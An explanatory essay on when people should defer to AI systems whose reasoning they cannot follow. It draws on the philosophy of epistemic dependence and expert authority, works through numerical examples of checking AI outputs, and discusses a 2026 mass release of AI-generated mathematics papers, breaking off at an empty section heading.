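# Relying on AI systems whose reasoning users cannot reconstruct: why people defer and why independent checking still matters

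## What does it mean to depend on reasoning you cannot follow?

Epistemic dependence means holding a belief when someone or something else has the reasons for it. Philosophers have mostly studied this dependence between people, such as a layperson and an expert or two scientists in different specialties, but people can now depend on AI systems in the same way. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can write a legal argument, a literature review or a mathematical proof faster than its user can read one. Users often defer to the system, which means they accept its conclusion because the system gave it, without assessing the reasons themselves. Philosophers disagree about when deference is rational and how much of their work on human experts applies to machines.

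A patient whose heart seems to skip beats sees a cardiologist, who records its electrical activity, reads the trace and tells her that she has premature ventricular contractions, extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. She believes the diagnosis, though she could not have made the recording competently herself and cannot judge whether it rules out something worse. If the cardiologist showed her the trace, she might not see how it relates to the diagnosis at all. She does know some facts about the cardiologist, such as their training, their hospital and the referral from her own doctor.

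Suppose a baker asks a language model whether to buy the building he rents. The answer is forty pages long, with cash-flow projections, a summary of the planning rules and sixty citations. He reads two pages and the conclusion, and decides to buy. Like the patient, he has not gathered the evidence himself, but his position is more mixed than hers. He could redo the arithmetic in an evening and read the sixty sources in a few weeks, but he lacks the training to assess the statistical method behind the projections. Neither he nor anyone else can follow step by step the computation that produced the text.

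### Hardwig's argument

The philosopher John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) opens with a list of beliefs he holds without having the evidence for them, including one about his heartbeat and the belief that smoking causes lung cancer. He argues that such beliefs are not irrational.

Hardwig counts as evidence anything that helps establish that a claim is true, including sound arguments. The cardiologist has evidence for the diagnosis and the patient has none, but the patient has good reasons to believe that the cardiologist has good reasons, because she has grounds for thinking that the cardiologist carried out the necessary inquiry. Hardwig holds that this gives her a good reason to believe the diagnosis.

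Hardwig admits that the patient's reason for believing the diagnosis is odd, since it concerns the cardiologist and not the heart. He says the case for the diagnosis gets no stronger when the patient learns that the cardiologist has evidence. A chain of people who each rely on the next must also end with someone who has the evidence, because nobody can establish a fact about a heart by investigating what other people believe about it. Readers who count anything that makes a claim more probable as evidence will object that the cardiologist's word is evidence. Hardwig anticipates this in a footnote, where he asks them to concede only that the patient's reasons depend logically on the cardiologist's, which is all that most of his argument needs. That dependence is hard to deny, because if the cardiologist misread the trace, the patient has no separate evidence about her heart to rely on.

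Hardwig still considers her belief rational. In any complex culture, people collectively know far more that bears on a person's beliefs than that person could ever learn. If it were irrational to believe things at second hand, individuals would become less rational as their culture learned more, which he thinks is absurd.

He then goes further and argues that relying on oneself is often the less rational course. The opposing ideal is Kant's maxim to think for oneself. Hardwig grants that a talented person could escape dependence on some experts, perhaps on any given one. A person who tried it across the board would end up with beliefs that are "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested". The patient should not diagnose herself, and should not read up a little and then diagnose herself either. She can ask other doctors about the cardiologist, but this only lengthens the chain: she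 now has reasons to believe that one doctor has reasons to believe that another has reasons. She can raise objections, but only someone with the cardiologist's competence can say whether they are any good, so she may have to accept that an objection fails while it still looks sound to her. (Whether the expert's verdict should replace her own reasons or merely be one weight among them is a further dispute, between the preemption view and the total evidence view.)

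Hardwig leaves laypeople some grounds for refusing to defer to an expert, who may be biased, lying or covering for colleagues. He observes that these suspicions matter more to laypeople than to fellow experts, who can test one another's arguments and will find the bad ones regardless of motive. Laypeople should suspend judgement if possible when the best experts disagree, and they cannot rationally defer if they cannot find out who the experts are.

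Scientists also depend on reasoning they cannot follow. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team measured some 300,000 events to isolate 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number. Hardwig offers two answers to the question of who knows the result, and leaves the choice to the reader. Either a person can know something "vicariously", without possessing the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it, or the community knows it and no individual does.

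Hardwig returned to the subject in *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), which Klemens Kappel quotes and analyzes in *Believing on Trust* (2014). Hardwig sets out what a hearer needs in order to learn something from a speaker. The hearer must know that the speaker said it, and must believe that she is sincere, that she is in a position to have good reasons, and that she actually has them when she thinks she does. Knowledge gained this way is in a sense blind, since the reasons that support it may be entirely in someone else's mind. In Hardwig's view, institutional checks on fraud do not remove the need for trust, so scientists have "no alternative to trust", and they have to trust one another's character too.

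Kappel is puzzled that Hardwig defends at length the principle that if one person knows that another knows something, the first person knows it too. The principle follows almost trivially, because nobody can know a falsehood and the first person need only draw the inference. And if hearers had good reasons at every link, justified belief would hold the chain together and trust would be unnecessary. Kappel is interested in the case where team members lack sufficient evidence that their colleagues did their part properly, but have no evidence that they did not. He treats trust there as a disposition to believe a source without first reasoning about it. On his account, which does not require the source to be a person, this disposition can yield knowledge if it discriminates between good and bad sources and gives way to contrary evidence.

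Other philosophers doubt that hearers trust as blindly as Hardwig claims. Miller and Freiman, in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, report the standard objection that people normally have indirect evidence about their sources, such as several reports that agree, signs of sincerity, or an expert's record of successful predictions. Boaz Miller replies by imagining a scientist who relies on a colleague in two cases. The colleague's evidence is sound in one and defective in the other, but everything the scientist can tell about the colleague is the same in both. If the scientist gains knowledge only when the colleague's evidence is sound, then the colleague's evidence makes the difference.

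### Opacity, and three ways of failing to check

In the physics collaboration, the understanding was spread among its members. Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, argues that computers changed this. He calls a process epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that matter to whether the result is justified. A process is *essentially* opaque to someone if it is impossible, given that person's nature, for them to know all of those elements.

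Under both definitions, whether something is opaque depends on the person. Humphreys notes that a step in a proof may be a relevant part of the justification for one reader and too trivial to count for another. The weaker definition is very easy to meet, since one unknown step is enough, so most of what anyone uses is opaque to them by that definition. In *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, Iñaki San Pedro proposes treating opacity as a matter of degree, which seems sensible.

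For Humphreys, the novelty lies in the stronger notion. He says that most simulations involve such quick and complicated calculations that people could not in practice retrace or follow them, even by working together. "Not in practice" is not quite the same as "impossible, given our nature". A person with a pencil could carry out any one of the multiplications, but the whole computation is out of reach, partly because life is short and partly because nobody could survey the result and see why it came out as it did. The baker's forty pages contain both of these distinct obstacles, along with a third that isn't a real one.

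Someone who could redo the arithmetic but doesn't make the effort is dependent by choice. That may be a good choice, and Hardwig remarks that he himself chooses where to be intellectually independent.

He could read all sixty sources, but it would take more time than he has. Scientists depend on each other for similar reasons. Kristina Rolin points out in *Trust in Science* that gathering and analysing evidence is often too slow or too expensive for a scientist working alone. Hardwig adds that a physicist who managed to repeat the 99-author experiment alone would finish long after the result had gone out of date.

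The baker could not follow the statistical method even with the pages in front of him and a free afternoon. Hardwig says he is in the same position with relativity, having lost what he calls a desperate struggle with freshman calculus. The baker could hire a statistician who can follow the method, but nobody can follow the computation inside the language model, so Humphreys's stronger notion applies there.

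A course in statistics or a shorter document would move some of the baker's problems from one heading to another. The forty pages are ordinary prose, so a reader who worked through them all would follow the argument, but not the process that produced it. If the premises are true and the argument is valid, that process hardly matters. It matters to the extent that the reader relies on it instead of working through the argument.

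### Knowing that, knowing why, and being able to check

People can want to know that an answer is true, to understand why it is true, and to be able to test it. Having one of these does not guarantee the others.

Under Hardwig's more permissive answer, the patient can know that she has premature contractions without knowing why the trace shows them. Hardwig takes the question further with the example of a physicist who tells him that a quark is a fundamental particle. He can confirm the physicist's credentials, but he does not know what a quark is, and he asks whether he can really know something he does not understand.

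Now suppose the cardiologist explains that a patch of tissue in the lower chambers of the heart fires too early. If this is true, the patient now has some idea why her heart skips. But she is no better able to check whether the explanation is true. A clear explanation of a disorder she does not have might have satisfied her equally well.

It is just as common to check a conclusion without understanding how it was reached. Anyone can confirm in a minute that a completed sudoku obeys the rules without learning how the solver found the solution. Reconstruction means retracing the steps to a conclusion well enough to see why it follows, while independent verification means testing the conclusion by a method whose errors do not depend on the source's errors. A second cardiologist with a new recording can independently verify a conclusion without the patient understanding it any better.

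Scholars disagree about how much it matters to understand why a claim is true. Angjelin Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, holds that knowledge proper requires grasping the basis on which a claim counts as true. Hila says that people who lack that grasp should consistently assess how reliable their sources are. Within their own field of competence, Hila argues, people have a duty to do both. Hila worries that reliable machine answers remove the incentive to understand anything. Hardwig is less worried, at least about people who rely on other people.

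### When the source is an AI system

The patient takes someone's word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, a hearer who does this credits the speaker with justification or knowledge. Ian Bell's *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026) surveys views on whether anyone can take a language model's word in this sense. Most definitions of testimony require an intention to communicate, which is a mental state, and Bell presumes that current systems have no mental states. Under those definitions, their output isn't testimony, even when it reads like it. Some philosophers are more willing to credit current systems with minds. Ori Freiman instead coined "AI-testimony" for outputs that resemble human testimony, and Rico Hauswald revised the concept of an epistemic authority so that a machine can be one. Bell prefers to keep the existing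 concepts and model the system *as if* it were a human testifier, as scientists do when they reason from analogies, while keeping track of where the analogy fails.

One such failure involves Hardwig's requirement that the hearer believe the speaker is saying what she really thinks. If a language model thinks nothing, the baker has no sincerity to assess. He needs something else, perhaps a record of how often the system is right about questions like his.

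Hardwig requires a chain of reliance to end with someone who has the evidence. Hila holds that language models reliably pass on information whose basis people have already established, so the chain runs through the machine but still ends in human understanding. This does not settle who has the reasons when a system produces an argument no person had made. Humphreys, writing about computational science, already speaks of "superior, non-human, epistemic authorities". Philosophers who credit AI systems with minds can say that the system has the reasons, while others may conclude that nobody has them until a person works through the argument.

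Finally, someone has to answer for mistakes. A patient can hold a careless cardiologist responsible. Inkeri Koskinen's *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (2023) builds on a common distinction between trust, which a person can betray, and reliance, which can be disappointed but not betrayed. Scientists have long relied on instruments that most of them do not understand. On Koskinen's reconstruction, the accepted view allows this as long as some trustworthy person understands the instrument and takes responsibility for it. Nobody fully fills that role for an essentially opaque AI system, though philosophers dispute whether science needs anyone to. The engineers who built the baker's language model can answer for how they trained and tested it, but they cannot retrace how it arrived at the advice to buy.

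## When is it rational to defer to a system more reliable than you are?

Suppose the baker had kept a record showing that the language model was right about questions like his far more often than he was. Suppose he also has misgivings about the building. On the preemption view, the answer of a source he recognises as an authority should replace his own reasons. On the total evidence view, he should weigh that answer together with his own reasons. Philosophers developed both views for human experts, and most of the dispute also applies to machines.

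### The case for setting your own reasons aside

Joseph Raz developed the idea of preemption for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, quotes her principle that an authority's belief in a claim p gives a person a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p". The person does not have to forget the other reasons. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, describes Zagzebski's example of a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. She knows that she is in a hurry and that tickets are expensive, but she doesn't weigh these facts when she decides to stop.

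Zagzebski thinks people may defer to a source when they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing it than by working the matter out themselves. Her main support is the track-record argument, which she takes from Raz. It concerns a person who can pick out a range of cases in which she is wrong more often than the authority. She makes up her own mind first, and when the two differ, she gives the authority's answer some extra weight. In the cases where this leads her to side with the authority, her error rate falls to the authority's, but where she still contradicts it, she keeps her own higher rate. She can therefore match the authority only by following it every time.

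Zagzebski also points to experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats learn to always pick green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to match the frequencies, guessing green on about three trials in four, which would make them right only about 62.5% of the time.

Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, give a different reason for a limited version of preemption. When a layperson learns what an authority believes, she typically also learns that someone better qualified has assessed the evidence she was relying on. Her own reading of that evidence then no longer supports any conclusion, even if the evidence is good.

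### The case for keeping them

Critics ask what happens when an authority says something absurd. Zagzebski considers a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. She replies that the patient trusts the doctor less than she trusts her own belief that nobody should take that many pills, so the doctor can stop being an authority for her. Lackey answers that the patient can only reach this conclusion by comparing the prescription with everything else she knows, and so is still weighing the doctor's advice against her own reasons.

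Lackey has two further objections to the track-record argument. First, someone who always follows the authority need not set her own reasons aside. She could weigh all the reasons, find that the authority's word always outweighs the rest, and give the same answers. Second, Lackey thinks there are better policies than always following the authority, such as following it except when one is certain that it is wrong. In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), she concludes that nobody should believe preemptively. Jäger is more moderate and accepts that preemption may be appropriate when a layperson is clueless and the authority is known to be highly reliable.

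The total evidence view looks strongest where a person's own reasons agree with the authority. In *Epistemic Authority*, Dormandy (2017) imagines a botanist on an Alpine hike who tells the group that some purple flowers are Bavarian gentians. If a hiker has already read up on gentians and reached the same conclusion, strict preemption would require her to rest her belief on the botanist's word alone. Preemptionists worry about double counting, because the botanist has probably used the same facts. Dormandy replies that the hiker's reading still gives her separate support, which would be just as strong if the botanist turned out to be a fraud.

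Dormandy treats contrary reasons differently. A real authority has more evidence than the layperson and assesses it better, so the layperson can assume that the authority has already considered and rejected any objection. The objection then has no force, just as the fact that a tie looks green is no evidence that it is green once you know the room has green lighting. Preempting such reasons would be "like muzzling a toothless dog". So when a layperson disagrees with a real authority, Dormandy's version of the total evidence view and Zagzebski's preemption give the same answer.

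Much depends on whether the authority really has considered the layperson's reasons. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, and took off without explaining. The instructor knew the route by heart, but nothing in the story suggests that he knew why the trainee had chosen 9,500 feet. (Bocheński followed him anyway.)

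### Right 95% of the time against 70%

The dispute is easier to assess with numbers. Take yes/no questions on which either answer is equally likely to be correct. The system is right 95% of the time and the user 70%. Their errors are independent, meaning that the user is no more likely to go wrong on the questions the system gets wrong than on the others. Out of 1,000 questions, the expected results are:

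| | User right | User wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 665 | 285 |
| System wrong | 35 | 15 |

The user and the system disagree on 320 questions, and the system is right on 285 of them, or about 89%. The user should therefore not switch to her own answer. Raz understates his case here, since a user who contradicts this system is wrong 89% of the time, compared with her usual 30%. If she kept her own answer in a random quarter of the disagreements, she would get about 888 questions right, instead of the 950 she would get by always following the system.

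The odds give the same result. The system's answer takes them from even to 19 to 1 (95 divided by 5). If the user disagrees, they are divided by 70/30, or about 2.3, which leaves roughly 8 to 1 in the system's favour. If she agrees, they rise to about 44 to 1. A user who weighs all the evidence correctly therefore gives the same 1,000 answers as one who preempts, relying on the system's record alone. But she is nearly 98% sure when she and the system agree and 89% sure when they don't, while the user who preempts is 95% sure throughout. So Dormandy's claim that contrary reasons have no force doesn't hold here, because they should lower the user's confidence even though they are too weak to change the answer.

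That drop in confidence is useful to anyone who can check some of the answers. The disagreements make up 32% of all cases and contain 35 of the system's 50 errors. A user with time to check 320 answers would find about 16 errors by choosing at random, and 35 by checking the disagreements. If every check reveals the right answer, her final accuracy is 98.5%, compared with 96.6% for random checking. In this example, she should never decide a question by her own judgement alone, but she can use it to choose which answers to check.

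Deference is less attractive when the source is only slightly more reliable than you are. Jäger remarks that people would not normally call a source an authority if it was right 80% of the time and they were right 78% of the time. If their errors were independent, the source would be right in only about 53% of disagreements. Dormandy notes that when the source is right 70% of the time and the person 60%, someone who badly wants to avoid false beliefs may do best to suspend judgement. On the same assumption, that source would be right in about 61% of disagreements.

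Under Lackey's policy of making exceptions when certain, a user overrides the system whenever she disagrees with it and feels certain. Suppose she feels certain about 200 of the 1,000 questions. If she is right on 99% of those, the policy corrects about 10 errors and introduces about 2. If she is right on only 90%, it corrects 9 and introduces 19. The policy improves accuracy only if she is right more often than the system when she feels certain, which here means more than 95% of the time. Lackey also suggests making exceptions when one *knows* that the authority is wrong. Those exceptions never introduce errors, because no one can know something false, but a user may not be able to tell whether she knows or only feels certain.

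All of this assumes that the user forms her own opinion. If she sees the system's answer first and copies it, they agree on all 1,000 questions, and nothing distinguishes the 50 errors from the rest. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives a proof that applies directly. If X and Y both believe a hypothesis H, the strength of the evidence for H is

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

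where X and Y stand for each one's believing H. The first fraction is what X's belief is worth alone, and the second is what Y's agreement adds. Let X be the system, so that the first fraction is 19. For the independent user the second is 70/30. For a user who copies, it is 1, because she agrees just as readily when the system is wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. She need not copy every time: someone who goes along with the system in 80% of cases, regardless of whether it is right, adds nothing either.

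Independence can also fail when nobody copies, because some questions are hard for everyone. Suppose the user is still right 70% of the time overall but also gets 80% of the system's mistakes wrong. The system is then wrong on only 10 of the 270 questions where they disagree. That 3.7% error rate is lower than its usual 5%, so she would do better to check the answers they agree on. The main disagreement between the two camps seems to me to be whether the user's judgment adds anything to the system's, which is mostly an empirical question. Her opinion adds nothing if the system's verdict already takes in everything she knows, as Constantin and Grundmann assume of an authority, but she loses something by setting it aside if she has information or a way of thinking that the system lacks.

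### Lange's rule for AI systems

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that some AI systems qualify as artificial epistemic authorities. He starts from Jäger's definition, which requires that the authority is substantially better placed than the user in some domain, that the user recognises this, and that the authority is able and prepared to help her find out what she wants to know. Lange also mentions Rico Hauswald's functional account, which emphasises being in a better position to supply reliable knowledge. No current system clearly qualifies on accounts that require an authority to have beliefs and communicate its reasons. Lange counts it against definitions that exclude AI systems that these systems already seem to serve as authorities.

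Others resist the label. Bell objects that revising concepts to suit AI does little to answer the important questions about it. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that AI systems can have genuine expertise and allow them at most a weak authority in some contexts. The track-record argument holds whoever is right, because it depends only on how often the source is correct. The label matters more to someone who wants an expert to do more than give correct answers. Lackey thinks experts should act as advisers who can answer questions about their judgements. She describes an oncologist who hasn't seen a patient's test results and tells him he has pancreatic cancer purely because a competent colleague said so. The oncologist may know the diagnosis but can't answer the patient's questions about it. A system that outputs only a diagnosis leaves its user in the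 patient's position.

Lange considers what he calls AI preemptionism, the view that an artificial authority's output should replace the user's own reasons. He sees its appeal, since some narrow systems are very accurate and never get tired. But he thinks opacity strengthens three familiar objections to preemption:

- **Uncritical deference.** An authority may have missed something the layperson knows. Users of an opaque system with an excellent record may simply assume that it has already taken their reasons into account.
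- **Entrenchment.** Lackey argues that preemption leaves members of cults and extremist groups no way to correct what their leaders taught them. Lange thinks AI systems could trap people more subtly, by shaping what they see while showing none of the hesitation or incoherence that can give a human leader away.
- **Losing one's own basis.** A doctor who adopts a system's diagnosis without knowing which features it relied on gives up her own medical reasoning and gets no other reasoning in return.

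The worry about entrenchment applies better to image classifiers than to chatbots, which often express doubt and can write out their reasoning, though that reasoning may not be reliable. Jäger also argues that Lackey's original objection works only if an authority is anyone whom people *believe* to be better placed. On a stricter definition, an authority must actually be better placed, so a cult leader doesn't count. Jäger admits that this doesn't help people who have already chosen the wrong person to defer to.

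Lange's alternative is a total evidence view on which users defer by default. They should withhold or revisit their deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

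In the 95%/70% example, this rule gives the same results as preemption. A user who is right 70% of the time isn't a comparably reliable authority, and if she worked from the same material as the system, her disagreement isn't a new reason either, so she defers on all 1,000 questions. Preemptionists also allow for most of Lange's exceptions. According to Jäger, Grundmann lets laypeople reject a supposed authority's claim if other authorities disagree, if it involves a logical mistake, or if it implies something that other disciplines show to be false.

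The real difference between Lange's view and strict preemptionism concerns reasons that the system did not consider. Suppose the baker knows that the council will close his street to traffic for a year but did not tell the language model. Lange would have him add this fact and ask again, or weigh it against the advice himself. A strict preemptionist would have to say either that the closure is one of the reasons the advice replaces, or that the system was never an authority on a question that left out the closure. The second reply is sensible, but it leads to the same behaviour as Lange's rule.

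Lange also defines the system's output as one reason to combine with the user's own, but his rule tells users either to defer or to hold back. A user who followed the rule mechanically would treat all 1,000 answers alike, although an answer she disagrees with is about five times as likely to be wrong as one she agrees with. Treating considered disagreement as a reason to check the system's answer, though not to switch to her own, would remove most of this mismatch.

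Lange expects few current systems to qualify as authorities. A system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, continuing checks on its reliability, and a way for users to notice when one of the exceptions applies. He thinks narrow medical imaging systems come close when they have undergone rigorous clinical validation and clinicians can question odd results. The baker's general-purpose chatbot is a much weaker candidate, so Lange's default of deferring probably doesn't apply to it.

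### Reliable on average

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of justification for beliefs. A belief has reliabilist justification if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can say why. Reflective justification requires the believer to have access to good reasons. A user who adopts the 95% system's answers has the reliabilist kind. If she also knows the system's record, she has a good reason to trust it, but no reason that bears directly on the question she asked.

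Hila argues that language models can supply only reliabilist justification, and that people who give up understanding for correct answers make their beliefs less justified overall. A reliabilist would reply that a user who goes from 70% accuracy to 95% has lost nothing. But even a reliabilist has reason to value the user's own reasoning, because the user in the worked example found 70% of the system's errors by forming her own opinion independently.

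Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, stress that a source can be reliable on average and still fail to recognise the limits of its reliability in a particular case. Generative systems may do very well on one task and fail on a similar one. A system that is right 95% of the time might be right on 99% of nine-tenths of the questions and on only 59% of the rest. On that last tenth, a user who is right 70% of the time would be right in about 62% of her disagreements with the system, so she should follow her own judgement there if she could tell which questions they were. Raz's argument applies only to the range of cases in which the authority does better, and with a language model the hard part is finding the limits of that range.

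Karnatak and colleagues want systems to indicate when an answer is uncertain or outside their reliable scope, and what users should do in that case. They also want users to be able to inspect and contest the basis of an answer. They point out that researchers often call reliance appropriate when people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. That measure doesn't distinguish a user who accepted a correct answer after examining the evidence from one who accepted it because of its confident tone.

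### How can a layperson identify a reliable source?

Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree when she can't judge the subject herself. Like Hardwig's other critics, he thinks her trust doesn't have to be blind, because she can have evidence about the experts themselves. He discusses five kinds: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), signs of bias, and track records.

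The arguments themselves are hard for a novice to judge because many of an expert's premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that she can't tell whether they are true. She may still notice that one expert rebuts every objection while the other leaves objections unanswered, and Goldman accepts this as some evidence of greater expertise. He puts much less weight on quick, smooth replies, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. Both signs lose most of their value with language models, because nearly all of them reply quickly and smoothly, and they can usually produce a rebuttal to any objection or argue the opposite side on request. The baker can still check some statements himself, such as whether the forty pages use the right rent and floor area.

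Agreement helps only to the extent that the sources are independent. Goldman's examples of worthless agreement are a guru's devoted followers and people repeating the same rumour. Two language models trained on much of the same text may share a mistake, and asking one model the same question again is even less informative. A surveyor who visits the building gives a better second opinion because she works from different evidence.

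Credentials are weaker evidence of competence for AI systems than for people. A medical degree is useful evidence for patients because a person who can pass the exams can usually handle related tasks too. AI systems' abilities are uneven, so a high exam score supports a narrower conclusion. Goldman also thinks novices can infer that people trained by proven experts are probably competent, but a good record for one version of a model is weaker evidence about the next.

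Users can still apply the test for bias to whoever evaluated an AI system. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Lange considers it an advantage of AI systems that they operate without social or economic pressures, but the companies that sell them do face such pressures, so it matters who ran the tests behind a published accuracy figure.

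Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that a novice can assess one even though she can't judge the expert's answers when they are given, because a statement can be esoteric at one time and easy to check later. Few people in 2001 could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will be able to see. Likewise, someone who can't repair an air conditioner can tell whether it works after the repair.

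This test suits AI systems well, and is in one way easier to apply to them than to people. Anyone with a thousand questions whose answers are known can put them all to a system in an afternoon, while no cardiologist would agree to answer that many. A small sample isn't enough, though. If a user checks twenty answers and finds one error, the system's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%.

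The baker has a harder problem, because he may not know for ten years whether the building was a good buy. He could ask the system about buildings on his street that sold ten years ago, but its training data may include what happened to them. He would also have to answer the same questions himself and record how often he is right, because otherwise he can't know how much weight his misgivings deserve.

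## Why does fast generation and slow checking lead to deference?

Even if the baker knew exactly how often his language model was right, he would still have to decide how much of its advice to check. The model wrote the forty pages in a few minutes, but checking all of them would take him weeks of reading and mean paying a statistician. He will probably redo the arithmetic, because it is easy to check, and accept the rest, though the mistakes may well be in the part he accepts.

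### When checking is easier than finding

Finding the prime factors of 8,051 by trying 2, 3, 5 and so on takes 23 divisions, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. For numbers hundreds of digits long, the search can take thousands of processors months, while the multiplication still takes a fraction of a second. As with a completed sudoku, the person checking doesn't need to know anything about the source, because a wrong answer fails the test however fluent or confident the source was.

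Mathematicians can get the same advantage for proofs by writing them in a proof assistant such as Lean, software that can check each step. Checking a Lean proof takes no mathematical talent, but it may take a lot of hardware. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes an attempt to compile 13 million lines of Lean code that Anthropic had generated to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's own computer quickly ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to provide access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.

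An ordinary written proof is harder to check, because a person has to follow it. This used to be manageable, since a mathematician might spend years finding a proof that a colleague could read in weeks. If a language model finds the same proof in an afternoon, the colleague would still need weeks to read it.

Other kinds of work have never been easier to check than to produce. A reader can look up every paper cited in a literature review, but the review's worst mistake may be leaving out a paper, which the reader can find only by searching the literature again. Nobody can test a forecast that rents on the baker's street will rise by 4% a year until those years have passed. The advice to buy the building is harder still to check, because even then the baker won't know how he would have done if he had kept renting.

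Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check, and on open-ended ones. They note that most attempts to measure whether AI can automate AI research use verifiable tasks, on which AI systems have improved rapidly. When they gave frontier AI agents open-ended research to do, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. The researchers plan to repeat the test as models improve.

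If they are right, AI systems are least reliable on the tasks where checking takes the most effort and reveals the least. A user who has confirmed a hundred factorisations or seen a hundred pieces of code pass their tests has learned little about how far to trust the system's strategic advice.

### What a check is worth

On average, a check is worth making when

$$p \times d \times L > C$$

where *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check finds the error if there is one, *L* is the loss from an error that nobody finds, and *C* is the cost of the check.

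Suppose a small firm uses a language model to draft its contracts. A mistake that nobody finds costs the firm £1,000. A clerk can read a draft for £30 and finds 80% of the mistakes. If 10% of the drafts contain a mistake, each reading saves an average of 0.10 × 0.80 × £1,000 = £80, so the firm should pay for it. If only 1% do, each reading saves £8 and the firm should stop. Checking breaks even when 3.75% of the drafts contain a mistake.

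Suppose the firm starts with the worse model and has the clerk read all 100 contracts it drafts that year. It later switches to the better model, stops checking, and drafts 2,000 contracts a year because they have become so cheap.

| | 100 contracts, 10% error rate, all checked | 2,000 contracts, 1% error rate, none checked |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a mistake | 10 | 20 |
| Mistakes found | 8 | 0 |
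| Loss from the remaining mistakes | £2,000 | £20,000 |
| Spending on checks | £3,000 | £0 |
| Loss and checks, per contract | £50 | £10 |

Both decisions were sensible. Reading all 2,000 contracts would have cost £60,000 and prevented only £16,000 of losses. Yet the firm's losses from undetected mistakes have risen tenfold. The firm now drafts twenty times as many contracts. The new model makes mistakes a tenth as often, but the share of contracts that go out with a mistake has only halved, from 2% to 1%, because the clerk used to catch most mistakes.

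The firm may be happy with this result, since each contract now costs it £10 instead of £50, but its customers might not be if they bear part of the £20,000.

### 722 papers in one day

Mathematics recently went through a much larger version of this change. OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, at a pace that surprised the company's mathematicians. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. It counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

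OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which announced the release, reports that an average result took computing equivalent to roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) converts this very roughly to between $100 and $1,000. Most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026), so it also used computing time on the failures. If each failure took as long as an average success, OpenAI used about 32 hours of computing per solved problem, which is still less than a working week.

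Lean can take over much of the checking, but only for results that someone has formalised, meaning written out in Lean. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI had formalised 300 main results out of 719 manuscripts, or about 42%. Xena puts the share of papers with some Lean code at around 45%, though the code does not always state the paper's main theorem. The formalised share had been higher when there were fewer manuscripts. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results that cost roughly $2,000 in total to find. People worked with the model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then formalised all ten results.

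About 420 manuscripts therefore had no formalised main result. OpenAI cautioned in its notes that unformalised findings might contain errors, as Chen reported in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026). The day after the release, the company withdrew three of the papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. By 10 October, 14 other proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics.

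We can't calculate an error rate from these numbers, because people can only find errors in papers they have read, and most of the 420 were only a few days old. Three withdrawals out of 420 is 0.7%, but if mathematicians had closely read 40 of the papers by then, the estimate would be 7.5%. With the contract firm's costs, checking would be a waste of money at 0.7% and a good investment at 7.5%.

The model's record looks far better than that of AI systems earlier in the year. The Sociable reported that in the First Proof test in early 2026, AI systems confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up under expert review. The comparison is rough, because the problems were different and OpenAI chose which results to release in October. Still, mathematicians who know that eight proofs in ten are wrong will read a proof before relying on it, but they may well stop doing that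 once they think nearly all the proofs are right.

#### What reading the rest would take

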